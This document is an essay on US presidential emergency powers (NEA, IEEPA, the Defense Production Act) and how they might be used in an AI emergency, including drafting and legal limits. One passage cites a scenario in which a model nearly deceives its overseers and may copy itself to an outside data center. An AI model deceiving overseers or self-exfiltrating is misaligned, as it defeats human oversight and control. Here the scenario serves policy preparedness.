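# Declaring an AI Emergency under Existing US Presidential Powers

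## Why the finding of an AI emergency falls to the president

Under United States law, the president creates a national emergency by formally declaring one. The declaration does little on its own, but it activates powers that Congress has placed in other statutes over the past century or so, such as powers to block financial transactions, call up reservists or close communications facilities. Congress has written no such statute for artificial intelligence. If an AI system began doing serious damage tomorrow, or if a developer's tests suggested that its next model could, the federal government would have to respond under laws that earlier Congresses wrote for wars, sanctions and shortages.

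In September, Phillips (2026) reported in *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* that President Donald Trump says the government can already rein in AI threats under the Defense Production Act and existing national security laws. Experts warned in the same article that nobody has tested these tools against frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. During the Biden administration, *The White House*, a chapter in an AI report by the liberal Center for American Progress, also listed the Defense Production Act and emergency economic powers among the tools a president could use, but added that every proposal needed further vetting.

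### Event, finding, declaration, orders

The phrase "declaring an AI emergency" can cover four separate things. The event is what happens in the world, such as an AI system breaking into a hospital network. The finding is an official's judgment that the event meets a statute's test. The declaration is the formal statement that a national emergency exists, which the president publishes and sends to Congress. The orders are instructions to a company or an agency about how to respond. People confuse the four partly because presidents often put the last three into one document.

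For example, Trump signed Executive Order 13920 in May 2020 to deal with foreign equipment in the electric grid. In the order, which is reprinted in the notes to the U.S. Code's *Declaration of national emergency by President*, he found that foreign adversaries were creating and exploiting weaknesses in the grid. He also determined that the unrestricted foreign supply of grid equipment was an "unusual and extraordinary threat", a phrase from the statute he meant to use. He declared an emergency "in light of these findings" and then prohibited certain purchases.

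The steps were further apart with COVID-19. Doctors in Wuhan detected the virus in December 2019. The secretary of health and human services declared a public health emergency under a separate statute on January 31, 2020, and the World Health Organization called the outbreak a pandemic on March 11. Trump proclaimed a national emergency on March 13 and dated it back to March 1. The World Health Organization's judgment had no force of its own under American emergency law, but Trump cited it as one of several reasons for his proclamation.

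By law, the president decides whether a national emergency exists, and a later president can reach the opposite conclusion. Donald Trump declared an emergency at the southern border in February 2019. On his first day in office, Joe Biden determined that the declaration "was unwarranted" and ended it.

### The default certifier

Even a sound finding of emergency does not let a president act without authority from a statute or the Constitution. The leading case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), in which the Supreme Court refused to uphold President Truman's seizure of the steel industry during a strike. Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion explained that a president has the most power when acting with the authorization of Congress, only the independent powers of the office when Congress is silent, and the least power when defying the will of Congress. Jackson suspected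 that the Constitution's framers had left out a general emergency power because they feared that such powers "would tend to kindle emergencies". He thought Congress had already found a better technique, which was to grant the powers by statute in advance and leave them dormant until a president proclaims an emergency. An order to an AI company that rested only on the president's own sense of danger would therefore have a weak legal basis.

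The president therefore needs a statute, and there are many. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, spent two years cataloguing the powers that a declaration unlocks, finishing in December 2018. None of the emergency statutes names AI as a trigger or assigns an expert body to determine whether an AI emergency exists. For disease, the secretary of health makes that determination with advice from the department's doctors, but no comparable arrangement exists for AI. In 2024, *AI Emergency Preparedness*, by Wasil, Smith and colleagues, urged the government to define "triggers" for its AI response plans in advance and to settle which agency is responsible for what. The recommendation implies that the government had done neither.

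The finding falls to the president by default. Congress authorized the president to declare national emergencies in general, and that authority covers AI because no one has written a special rule for it. Congress did not choose the president as the best judge of dangerous AI systems. A company's safety team or a government testing laboratory might reach the right conclusion weeks earlier, but that conclusion would be evidence for the president to consider and would not establish a national emergency. Some other officials hold narrower powers of their own.

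The nonpartisan Congressional Research Service's *National Emergency Powers* (2019) describes an emergency as sudden, grave and in need of immediate response, but also as a matter of perception, which raises the question "Who discerns this phenomenon?" It calls the Constitution a possible but "not always conclusive" guide to the answer. Congress could settle who makes that judgment for AI. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the November 2026 midterm elections, but as of December 1 it was still unclear what shape their AI effort would take (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

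### Three statutes and a common mistake

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 (NEA) sets the procedure for using special powers that other acts of Congress grant during a national emergency. It authorizes the president to declare the emergency, and the powers can't be used until the president does. The NEA itself grants no power over companies and doesn't define an emergency, so the president need not find anything in particular to satisfy it. The Congressional Research Service's *Definition of National Emergency under the National Emergencies Act* (2019) sensibly concludes that the test has to come from whichever other statute the president invokes. One military construction law, for example, applies only to an emergency "that requires use of the armed forces". Many others refer simply to war or national emergency, which may imply that the emergency must be about as grave as a war. A court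 might also decline to rule on a declaration because the NEA provides no standard for judging it.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) lets the president block or regulate transactions that involve a foreign interest. To use it, the president must find an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy, with its source "in whole or substantial part outside the United States", and declare a national emergency over that threat. Even a grave threat does not qualify without a substantial foreign source, which is a serious limitation because most of the AI systems that worry US officials come from American companies.

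The Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA) lets the president direct, fund and question private industry. The president also makes the finding it requires, which concerns the needs of national defense. Akin's *Presidential Determination Pursuant To Section 303 Of The Defense Production Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that in October 2026 Trump determined that domestic petroleum production, refining and logistics capacity were essential to national defense. But CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* reported that the administration's plan that month to spend $150 million under the act on gasoline and diesel output was the latest effort to lower fuel prices.

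Most of the DPA does not depend on a declared emergency. Congress passed the act in September 1950, and Truman did not proclaim the Korean War emergency until December 16. The Congressional Research Service places it among the laws permanently available to a president, apart from the standby laws that a declaration activates, although most of the act lapses unless Congress renews it. Phillips gave the next expiry as December 2026. The common belief that the whole act requires a declared emergency is understandable, since both Trump and Biden used it during the COVID-19 emergency and a few of its provisions do mention declared emergencies. Section 303, for instance, allows the president to waive some of its requirements on federal purchases during a declared emergency, or on a separate finding about a shortfall that would harm defense.

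The distinction matters for AI because a president could give a frontier developer an order under the DPA by making a finding about national defense, without finding that an AI emergency existed. The expiry dates and congressional review that come with a declared emergency would not apply. Critics have long complained that such findings can be stretched too far. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* lists the pandemic, the war in Ukraine, clean energy and mineral production among recent uses, and Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, objects to an "ever-expanding definition of national defense". The Senate Special Committee on National Emergencies and Delegated Emergency Powers (1976) had the same concern, but its example was an order for three million tropical uniforms for Vietnam. Gasoline prices are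 a better example, because wartime uniforms clearly serve national defense.

### One emergency that turned out to be four

The NEA came out of a Senate inquiry into a single old emergency. In 1972 Senators Frank Church and Charles Mathias, troubled by the war in Vietnam, persuaded the Senate to set up a committee on the consequences of ending Truman's 1950 proclamation, which was still in force. The staff found that three other emergencies had never been ended. Franklin Roosevelt had declared one over banking in 1933, and Richard Nixon had declared one over a postal strike in 1970 and another over the balance of payments in 1971. The *Summary of Emergency Power Statutes* (October 1973), published by the Senate Special Committee on the Termination of the National Emergency, reported that the country had been in a declared emergency since March 9, 1933, and that neither Congress nor the executive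 branch had a complete list of the powers this gave the president.

The committee had to compile its own list of provisions. The Air Force had the U.S. Code on computer tape at a facility in Colorado, and the committee searched it for words such as "national emergency", "war" and "invasion", which produced several thousand citations. Two teams separately went through the printouts to remove the trivial ones, and the staff then checked the rest by hand against the original statutes and committee reports. They ended with 470 provisions. That figure is still used, but the Congressional Research Service notes that some of the 470 needed no declaration at all, so it is not a count of the powers that a declaration activates.

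The senators were alarmed by the history of the 1933 emergency. Roosevelt closed the banks under the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, a wartime law, although the country was not at war. Congress approved three days later, after 38 minutes of debate in the House, and extended the law to "any other period of national emergency declared by the President". In 1968, Lyndon Johnson used the same section of the law to control American companies' investments abroad.

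Gerald Ford signed the NEA on September 14, 1976. The act ended powers based on the old proclamations after two years. It also required future presidents to name the powers they were activating and to renew each emergency annually or let it lapse. It was meant to address emergencies that never ended and powers that nobody had counted. It only partly succeeded, because by February 2019 presidents had declared 53 emergencies under the new rules and 31 were still in effect.

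Congress briefly considered a test for the finding. The House bill would have required the president to find that a proclamation was "essential to the common defense, safety, or well-being" of the country. According to the Congressional Research Service, a Senate committee removed this wording because it considered it too broad and unclear, and because it might be read as a new grant of authority to declare emergencies. White House papers at the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library nonetheless describe the final bill as one that would authorize the president to proclaim emergencies. The House wording probably would not have restrained any president, since the president would have made that finding too.

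### What an AI emergency could be

The phrase covers at least three situations, and the legal position differs in each.

An AI system might act outside its developer's control. In a scenario Wasil and colleagues work through, a company uses a new model to automate its own research, speeding it up about tenfold. Tests show the model can nearly deceive the people overseeing it and may soon be able to copy itself to an outside data center. The company continues because it fears a less careful competitor. If the developer and its computers are American, IEEPA fits poorly because the threat comes from inside the country. The president would have to rely on the DPA or one of the scattered standby statutes, and it is far from clear that any of them supports an order to shut a system down.

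An attack by a hostile state's AI is legally simpler than the theft of an American model. If a foreign government's system attacked American networks, the president could make the IEEPA finding much as Trump did for the power grid. If a foreign actor stole an American model's weights, the numerical values that make up the trained system, the danger would then be abroad, which probably meets the requirement of a substantial foreign source, but blocking transactions would not recover the weights.

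A sudden jump in AI capability, shown only by test results before any harm has occurred, may not fit ordinary definitions of an emergency. The dictionary that the Congressional Research Service consults defines an emergency as "unforeseen", and in 1934 the Supreme Court compared one to a fire or flood that nobody could reasonably anticipate. AI researchers have been predicting such jumps for years, so a challenger could argue that the danger is a matter for ordinary legislation. Presidents have not limited themselves to unforeseen events, though. The grid order responded to a weakness that had been growing for some time, and cited no particular attack. The DPA avoids the problem because national defense planning is supposed to prepare for future threats.

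In this last situation, the president would also depend heavily on the developer for the facts, because the developer would have the test results. In Wasil and colleagues' scenario, the employees worried about those results do not know which official to call.

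## How a national emergency is declared

The National Emergencies Act (50 U.S.C. §§1601-1651) has only six sections, and almost all of it is about procedure. Nothing in it would stop a president from finishing the initial paperwork for a declaration within a day.

### From declaration to renewal

Section 1621 requires the president to "immediately" send the declaration to Congress and publish it in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal of official documents. The statute's term for the declaration is a proclamation, but presidents often use executive orders instead, as Trump did when he declared an emergency over the power grid. A declaration can also be retroactive. On September 14, 2001, George W. Bush declared that a national emergency had existed since September 11.

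Under section 1631, even after a declaration, no one can use an emergency power until the president specifies which provisions of law the government will act under. Bush's proclamation, which appears in the notes to the U.S. Code, listed nine provisions, most of them about military and Coast Guard personnel. When Trump declared a new emergency at the southern border in January 2025, he named two, one for calling up reservists and one for military construction. The president can list the provisions in the declaration or add more later by executive order, which must also be sent to Congress and published in the Federal Register. In an AI emergency, a president could therefore declare first and choose further powers as the facts became clearer.

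On September 23, 2001, Bush declared a second emergency over the September 11 attacks so that the Treasury could impose financial sanctions under IEEPA, which requires a separate finding.

Section 1641 requires the president to keep a file and index of all significant orders issued during the emergency, and each agency to do the same for its rules and regulations. Copies go to Congress "promptly under means to assure confidentiality where appropriate". The confidentiality provision would be useful in an AI emergency because an order might describe a weakness in a model that attackers could exploit. The president could send the sensitive details to Congress privately but would still have to publish the declaration and the list of statutes.

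The president must also report spending on the emergency within 90 days after the end of each six-month period, and submit a final report within 90 days after the emergency ends.

Under section 1622(d), an emergency ends on its anniversary unless the president renews it. To renew, the president publishes a notice in the Federal Register and sends it to Congress during the 90 days before the anniversary. The grid emergency that Trump declared on May 1, 2020, ended on May 1, 2021, because Biden did not renew it, and Trump declared another in August 2026. Renewal takes very little work. Bush and his successors have renewed the September 14 emergency every year, and Biden's 2024 notice did so because "the terrorist threat continues".

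The table applies the deadlines to a hypothetical AI emergency declared on March 1, 2027. It includes the requirement that each house of Congress meet every six months to consider a vote on ending the emergency.

| Step | Section of 50 U.S.C. | Deadline | Date in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declare, publish and send to Congress | 1621 | Immediately | March 1, 2027 |
| Name the statutes | 1631 | Before anyone uses an emergency power | March 1 or later |
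| Send orders and regulations to Congress | 1641(b) | Promptly | No fixed date |
| Each house meets to consider a vote on ending the emergency | 1622(b) | Within six months, then every six months | By September 1, 2027 |
| Report spending | 1641(c) | Within 90 days after each six-month period | About November 30, 2027 |
| Renew | 1622(d) | In the 90 days before each anniversary | December 2, 2027, to February 29, 2028 |
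| Final spending report | 1641(c) | Within 90 days after the emergency ends | Depends on the end date |

The early deadlines require only paperwork, and the later ones are far apart. Congress might not see the first spending figures until almost nine months after the declaration. This schedule suits a sanctions program that runs for decades much better than an AI emergency, in which the important decisions might all come in the first week.

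### What the Act leaves out

The Act does not define "emergency" or set a standard of evidence. The president does not have to consult experts or anyone else, or publish the facts behind the decision. The president must publish only the declaration itself, which can be very short.

Presidents have offered varying amounts of evidence when declaring emergencies. Bush gave his reasons in a single sentence in his 2001 proclamation, which was enough because everyone knew about the September 11 attacks. In the COVID-19 proclamation, Trump reported that 1,645 people in 47 states had caught the virus as of March 12, 2020, and that its spread threatened to strain hospitals. In his 2025 border proclamation, he described an "invasion" but gave no count of crossings. All three proclamations satisfied the NEA, which does not require presidents to provide evidence.

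Other statutes sometimes add requirements that apply only when the government uses the powers they grant. During the pandemic, for example, the Social Security Act required the secretary of health and human services to give Congress a certification and advance written notice before waiving certain Medicare and Medicaid rules.

The omissions matter more for AI than they did for terrorism or disease. The public could see the attacks of September 11, and hospitals all over the country were testing for the virus. But outsiders can't check the president's account of a dangerous model unless somebody publishes the developer's evidence.

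The government has a possible source of expert advice. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity that sets a policy of "working collaboratively with the private sector" (Federal Register, 2026). According to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, the order creates a voluntary framework in which the National Security Agency (NSA), the Treasury and the cybersecurity agency CISA develop a secret benchmark for identifying frontier models, which the NSA then uses to evaluate new models.

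A president could cite an NSA evaluation as grounds for declaring an emergency, but the NEA doesn't require such an evaluation. The benchmark measures whether a model belongs in the frontier category, not whether it has caused a crisis. Because the benchmark is secret, a company or a court would have trouble checking a declaration that relied on it.

Congress could require an expert finding for AI emergencies, but the law would need specific wording to override the NEA's rules on declaring and ending emergencies. Under section 1621, a law passed after September 14, 1976, overrides those rules only if it refers to them and declares that it supersedes them. Without that wording, a law creating an expert panel might leave the president free to ignore the panel.

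### How many powers, and which ones could touch AI

The Brennan Center counts 150 emergency powers. Thirteen need a declaration by Congress, and a president can activate the other 137 alone. At the end of August 2026, 51 emergencies were in force, compared with 31 in February 2019. The 51 include three orders from February 2025 on drugs from Canada, Mexico and China, which the notes to the U.S. Code treat as extensions of the border emergency. Counting them that way gives a total of 48. The oldest emergency still in force is Jimmy Carter's 1979 order freezing Iranian government property.

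Most of the 137 powers have nothing to do with AI. One allows the Coast Guard to recall retired officers. Only a few seem plausible in an AI emergency:

- IEEPA is the power that presidents use most, and it reaches transactions with a foreign element.
- Section 12302 of title 10 allows the military to call up the Ready Reserve, which could supply people with cybersecurity skills to defend or repair networks.
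- Section 2808 of title 10 allows military construction that Congress has not separately authorized, if the emergency requires the armed forces. The Pentagon might use it for secure computing facilities or power supplies at its bases.
- Section 706 of the Communications Act lets the president control or close certain communications facilities. Its conditions differ for radio and wire, and Congress wrote it long before data centers existed.
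- Section 1135 of the Social Security Act allows the health secretary to relax Medicare, Medicaid and patient-privacy rules. It also needs a public health emergency, so it would help only if an AI attack disabled hospitals or an AI system helped someone cause an outbreak.
- Public Law 85-804, a 1958 act, allows defense contracts outside the usual rules. Section 1651 exempts it from the NEA's procedures.

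None of these provisions mentions AI models or training runs. Several would help the government recover from an AI attack by supplying staff, buildings or flexible rules, but they give it little control over the company whose system caused the damage. The DPA gives it more control over companies.

### The energy emergency of January 2025

Trump's national energy emergency, Executive Order 14156, is the closest thing to a declaration based on a technology forecast. He signed it on January 20, 2025, the same day as the border proclamation. In it he found that the country's capacity to produce, move and refine energy was far too small for its needs. He blamed his predecessor's policies and cited high prices and hostile foreign actors. He also predicted that the shortage would get much worse because the next generation of technology would need so much power. AI data centers are the obvious example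 of such technology.

Trump used IEEPA's phrase when he called the shortage an "unusual and extraordinary threat", but he did not invoke IEEPA. The only emergency statute he named in the way section 1631 requires was the military construction power in section 2808. Otherwise he told agencies to identify and use any lawful emergency powers they had. He directed them to speed up Clean Water Act permits and Endangered Species Act reviews, and to send him recommendations if they thought they needed the DPA or the power to take private land.

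Much of the order's practical effect therefore came from emergency procedures already in agencies' own rules. The declaration gave agencies a reason to use those procedures but did not change the conditions attached to them.

The order's definition of energy also weakened its case. It covers oil, gas, coal, uranium, biofuels, geothermal heat, hydropower and critical minerals, but not wind or solar power. Excluding two of the fastest ways to add electricity is hard to reconcile with an urgent shortage of it.

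Fifteen states, led by Washington and California, sued in federal court in May 2025. They argued that there was no emergency, since American energy production was at record levels, and that agencies were illegally using shortcuts meant for disasters. The argument about shortcuts was stronger because the Army Corps of Engineers' permit rules, unlike the NEA, contain a test for an emergency that the court could apply. The rules refer to unacceptable hazards to life, significant loss of property, or immediate and unforeseen economic hardship, and a forecast of rising demand doesn't obviously meet any of these.

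The emergency was still in force at the end of August 2026. For AI, the order is evidence that a president is willing to declare an emergency over a danger that lies mostly in the future. It also indicates that opponents would challenge the agency actions that follow such a declaration. If a president declared an emergency because a model might become dangerous next year, each agency that acted on it would still have to satisfy the wording of its own statute and regulations.

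### What an AI declaration would need to contain

Imagine that a foreign group uses AI agents to break into American hospitals and payment networks. The NEA would accept a declaration of two or three sentences. A declaration that officials could use, and that lawyers could defend, would need more:

1. **The facts.** The president would describe what happened, when, and which systems were involved, and name the agency that established it. The COVID-19 proclamation is a reasonable model, with its dates and case counts. Sensitive evidence could go to Congress in a confidential annex.
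2. **The systems covered.** The declaration would identify the AI agents behind the attack by name or by a measurable feature, so that companies would know whether it concerned them.
3. **The findings.** Each statute needs its own. For IEEPA, the president would find an unusual and extraordinary threat with a substantial foreign source. For military construction, the president would declare that the emergency requires the armed forces, as Trump did in the 2025 border proclamation.
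4. **The declaration.** One sentence would declare the emergency under the NEA and give its starting date.
5. **The powers.** The president would list each provision by its section number and name the official who may use it.
6. **Reports and an ending.** The 2025 border proclamation required a report from the defense secretary within 30 days and a joint report on conditions at the border within 90. An AI declaration could set similar deadlines and describe the conditions that would justify ending the emergency.

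Only the declaration and the list of powers come from the NEA itself. The findings come from the other statutes, and the rest is a matter of prudence. A president in a hurry would be tempted to leave out the definition and the ending, since no law insists on them. Now compare a vague version:

> The rapid growth of superintelligence is a grave threat to the United States. I therefore declare a national emergency and direct all agencies to use every available authority to protect the American people.

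This would probably count as a valid declaration, but it would activate no emergency powers, because section 1631 requires the president to name the statutes being used and the text names none. The president could name them in a later order. That order could not rely on IEEPA without a finding that the threat has a foreign source, and the vague text describes a domestic industry at least as well as a foreign attack. Meanwhile, agencies might act under their ordinary powers and describe the action as an emergency measure, which would invite a lawsuit like the one the states brought over the energy emergency.

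The vague version also has no natural limit on its scope or duration. After Trump declared the border emergency in January 2025, he issued orders in February that expanded it to cover the failure of Canada, Mexico and China to stop drug trafficking, and imposed tariffs. The Supreme Court later ruled that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs, but the emergencies stayed in force. A president could similarly expand an emergency over "the growth of Super Intelligence" to cover chip imports or electricity prices, and renew it every year because AI would still be growing.

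### The order to write "Super Intelligence"

I chose that phrase for the vague example because a real declaration would probably use it. On September 29, 2026, Trump signed an executive order telling the executive branch to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI". The order applies to official correspondence, public communications, websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory documents, but agencies don't have to rewrite earlier regulations, contracts or presidential actions. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* reprints the full text.

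In the order, "Super Intelligence" covers whatever counts as artificial intelligence under section 9401(3) of title 15, unless another law provides otherwise, so the new name doesn't change the legal meaning. Trump used the same definition in his January 2025 order on AI policy, according to the notes to the U.S. Code. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* summarizes it as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting real or virtual environments, for objectives that humans define. That covers a film recommendation service as well as a frontier model. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that surpasses people in every field.

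A declaration that used the new term without defining it could therefore be read too broadly or too narrowly. Under the statutory definition, the emergency would extend to almost every software company in the country. Under the ordinary meaning, it might extend to no existing system, and a developer could argue that its model fell outside the declaration. Even the statutory definition may not clearly cover a system that has escaped control, since a lawyer might dispute whether it was still pursuing "human-defined objectives". I think that argument would usually fail, because people gave the system its original task, but a drafter could easily prevent it.

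The definition may also change. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until November 28, 2026, to propose legislative language for a federal definition of "Super Intelligence". The proposal has to assess whether the new definition should modify, expand or replace the existing one. *What's In A Name?* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, points out that only Congress can change the statutory definition and that the order doesn't specify whether the proposal will be public. The firm also concludes that the order imposes no duties on private companies and has no penalties.

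Trump has since tried to extend the term beyond the government, announcing in November that the Securities and Exchange Commission would make it mandatory. However, The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) noted that a binding rule would probably need formal rulemaking and could face a First Amendment challenge.

A careful drafter could follow the order and still avoid most of the trouble. The declaration could use "Super Intelligence" once, define it by reference to section 9401(3) as that section read on the date of signing, and limit the emergency to particular models or to systems with a stated capability, such as breaking into protected networks without human help. Fixing the date would keep a later act of Congress from accidentally changing the emergency's scope. Quotations from statutes would keep the original wording, including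 "artificial intelligence".

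## Acting against an AI threat from abroad

If an AI threat came from another country, the president's emergency declaration would most likely cite the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). Presidents have used it since the 1970s to freeze the assets of hostile governments and to cut hackers and arms dealers off from American banks. Because IEEPA works by controlling property and transactions, it would be strong against a foreign AI company that needs American chips, customers or cloud computing, but weak against a program already running on computers abroad.

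### The tests in section 1701

Section 1701 of title 50 contains a test about the source of the threat and a test about the purpose of the response.

The source test requires the president to find an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes "in whole or substantial part" from outside the United States. IEEPA defines none of these words, and presidents have interpreted them broadly. In April 2025 Trump applied "unusual" to trade deficits that he called "large and persistent". By the same reasoning, a steady rise in the abilities of Chinese AI models could qualify.

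The words "substantial part" matter most when a threat is partly foreign and partly domestic. Suppose criminals abroad use a chatbot to write code that shuts down a pipeline, and both the model and its developer are in California. A president could reasonably find that a substantial part of the threat is foreign. However, in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court case about Trump's tariffs, Chief Justice John Roberts paraphrased the test as requiring a threat "originating primarily" outside the country, which is stricter than the statute. Roberts was only giving background, but a developer's lawyers would certainly quote him.

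Under the purpose test in the U.S. Code's *Presidential authorities*, the president may use the powers only to deal with the threat in the declaration. A new threat requires a new declaration. For example, an emergency declared over the theft of American model weights would not support a ban on a foreign translation app that is not involved in the theft.

The Court of International Trade relied partly on this test in 2025 when it ruled against Trump's drug tariffs. It found that taxing lawful imports put pressure on foreign governments without dealing directly with drugs. Higher courts decided the case on other grounds, so the trade court's reading is not settled law. That reading probably would not prevent a president from freezing a foreign AI company's assets to gain leverage over its government. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Supreme Court described frozen Iranian assets as a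 "bargaining chip" and had no objection to using them that way.

IEEPA also requires more explanation than the NEA. Under section 1703, the president must consult Congress beforehand "in every possible instance", but doesn't need its approval. After using the powers, the president must immediately report to Congress why the threat meets the source test, what the government will do about it and why those actions are necessary, and must update Congress at least every six months.

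### The powers and the foreign interest

Section 1702 allows the president to investigate, block, regulate, "direct and compel", nullify, void, prevent or prohibit many dealings in property, including buying, holding, using, transferring, importing and exporting it. Separate clauses cover foreign exchange, bank transfers and the movement of currency.

Most of these powers apply only if the person or property is subject to American jurisdiction and a foreign country or foreign national has "any interest" in the property. The president can therefore order an American cloud company to stop renting computers to a laboratory in Shanghai, but that order cannot control what the laboratory does on its own computers.

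Courts have read "any interest" broadly. When the Treasury froze the assets of the Global Relief Foundation, an Illinois charity, the charity argued that its money belonged to an American corporation. The Seventh Circuit rejected this argument in 2002, holding that foreigners could have an interest in property by benefiting from it, even if an American held the legal title.

A few other provisions in the U.S. Code would be useful in an AI emergency:

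- The president can require anyone to keep records and to give complete information, under oath, about transactions the statute covers. A cloud company might have to disclose which foreign customers had rented enough chips to train a large model.
- Companies that comply in good faith are immune from lawsuits over it. A cloud company could cut off a customer without fear of a claim for breach of contract.
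- Violators face a civil penalty of $250,000, which agencies adjust for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Willful violation is a crime.

Blocking property freezes it but does not change who owns it. The president can confiscate property only when the United States is engaged in armed hostilities or "has been attacked ...", and only from those who took part in or aided the hostilities or attack. George W. Bush used this power in March 2003 to take Iraqi government funds. It is unclear whether an attack by AI agents on American hospitals would count. The text does not require bombs or soldiers, but a court might hesitate to treat a computer intrusion as an attack.

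### Information that the president cannot block

Congress put several exceptions into section 1702. The president may not regulate or prohibit, "directly or indirectly", personal communications that do not involve a transfer of anything of value. The president also may not regulate the import or export of "information or informational materials". Lawyers call the second exception the Berman amendment, after Howard Berman, the congressman who sponsored it.

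Congress passed the Berman amendment in 1988, after officials had seized books and magazines from countries under embargo. It originally covered publications, films, posters, records, photographs, microfilm and tapes. In 1994 Congress added compact disks, CD-ROMs, artworks and news wire feeds, and extended the protection to information "regardless of format or medium of transmission". That wording is broad enough to include the internet, which was not yet widely used.

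The courts tested both exceptions in 2020. On August 6 Trump ordered a ban on transactions with ByteDance, the Chinese owner of the video app TikTok, because he feared China could collect Americans' data. The Commerce Department then barred app stores from offering TikTok and, from November, barred American companies from hosting its data or carrying its traffic. TikTok sued in Washington, and three people who earned their living from videos on the app sued in Pennsylvania.

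The government argued that it was regulating services between businesses, not the videos. In *TikTok v. Trump*, Judge Carl Nichols found that the restrictions probably still regulated informational materials indirectly, because nobody could exchange videos on an app that American companies could not carry. He also rejected the argument that users' messages lost their protection because they had economic value to TikTok. On that theory, almost no message on a commercial service would be a protected personal communication. In *Marland v. Trump*, the videomakers' case, Judge Wendy Beetlestone agreed that the ban reached informational materials. Together the two judges blocked all the restrictions.

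These were preliminary rulings by trial judges, and Joe Biden revoked the order in June 2021 before any appeals court ruled. They are still the best guide to how the exceptions apply to software that carries information. Congress later avoided the exceptions by passing a separate law that required ByteDance to sell TikTok or lose its American distribution. The Berman amendment did not apply to that law because it limits only the powers in IEEPA. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025.

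### Chatbot answers, source code and weights

No court appears to have decided whether the Berman amendment protects the products of AI companies. Courts could easily reach different conclusions about a chatbot's answers, the source code around a model and the model's weights.

The exception for informational materials most plausibly covers chatbot answers, which consist of text, images and sometimes video and so closely resemble the items Congress listed. The main difficulty is a Treasury rule for several sanctions programs that limits the exception to materials "fully created and in existence" at the time of the transaction. A chatbot writes its answer after the customer asks, so the Treasury could treat the service as custom work. But the statute doesn't contain that phrase, and since 2024 courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law. The personal-communications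 exception would help less, because a chatbot isn't a person and many customers pay for the service.

It is harder to say whether the Berman amendment covers source code. Appeals courts have held that the First Amendment gives source code some protection, because programmers use it to explain ideas to each other. Published code also looks much like a technical manual. But the Treasury generally treats software that falls under export controls as outside the Berman amendment.

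Model weights are the hardest case. The argument for covering them under the exemption for informational materials is that the words "regardless of format" and "including but not limited to" are very broad, and weights are a file of numbers that people download. But unlike books and films, weights are valuable because they make a computer do something, not because people read or watch them. A judge might decide that they resemble a machine part more than a publication. This is probably the better view for a model that can break into networks, but it is less convincing for a small model that mostly answers questions.

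If model weights are informational materials, the president would have an easier time stopping Americans from sending a model to China than from downloading a Chinese one. Congress excluded from the Berman amendment certain exports that the government controls for other reasons, such as stopping the spread of weapons, but made no similar exclusion for imports. The export exclusion could allow limits on sending American weights abroad. The Biden administration added the weights of the most advanced closed models to the export-control list in January 2025, although the Trump administration announced in May that it would rescind the rule. The exclusion also refers to sections of an older export law that Congress repealed in 2018, so lawyers would argue about whether it still applies.

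### Emergencies already in force

A president facing a foreign AI threat might not need a new declaration, because several existing emergencies cover parts of the subject. The table includes the 2015 cyber emergency, since the 2021 order on cloud customers depends on it.

| Order | Subject | Relevance to AI | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13694 (April 2015) | Malicious cyber activity from abroad | Sanctions on foreign hackers | Renewed in March 2026 |
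| 13873 (May 2019) | Foreign information technology | Bans on foreign software and equipment | Renewed in May 2026 |
| 13984 (January 2021) | Foreign customers of American cloud companies | Identity checks | No emergency of its own; continues under Order 13694 |
| 14105 (August 2023) | American investment in sensitive technology abroad | Limits on funding Chinese AI and chips | Renewed in August 2026; Congress has also written the program into law |

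Barack Obama's 2015 declaration covers cyber activity "originating from, or directed by" people abroad, according to the Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026). The phrase "directed by" is useful for AI because a foreign group could direct an attack from abroad while its AI agents ran entirely on rented computers in Virginia.

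In January 2021, on the last full day of his first term, Trump told the Commerce Department to make cloud companies verify the identities of foreigners who rent their computers. In October 2023 Biden told Congress that he was adding record-keeping and reporting requirements for foreigners who used American cloud services, including to train large AI models with potentially harmful capabilities (White House, 2023). The Commerce Department proposed rules the following January. Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office, which removed the basis for the requirements on AI training. The 2021 order stayed in effect, and the Federal Register still listed it among the steps taken under the cyber emergency when Trump renewed that emergency.

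The 2019 emergency over information technology would be the quickest way to act against a foreign AI product. Trump renewed it for a year beyond May 15, 2026, because some foreign technology could make it possible to exploit vulnerabilities with "potentially catastrophic effects" (Federal Register, 2026). The Commerce Department used this authority in June 2024 to ban the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software in the United States. A Chinese AI agent with access to a company's files and passwords poses a similar risk, and the department could act against it without waiting for a new declaration. Trump also based the TikTok ban on this emergency, so the Berman amendment would still apply.

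In 2023, Biden declared an emergency after finding that countries of concern, in practice China, were exploiting American investment to develop military and intelligence technology. The Treasury's rules, which took effect in January 2025, ban some investments in Chinese AI companies and require investors to report others. For general-purpose models, the ban applies when training uses more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. Trump renewed the emergency for a year on August 3 (Federal Register, *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to the Advancement by Countries*, 2026).

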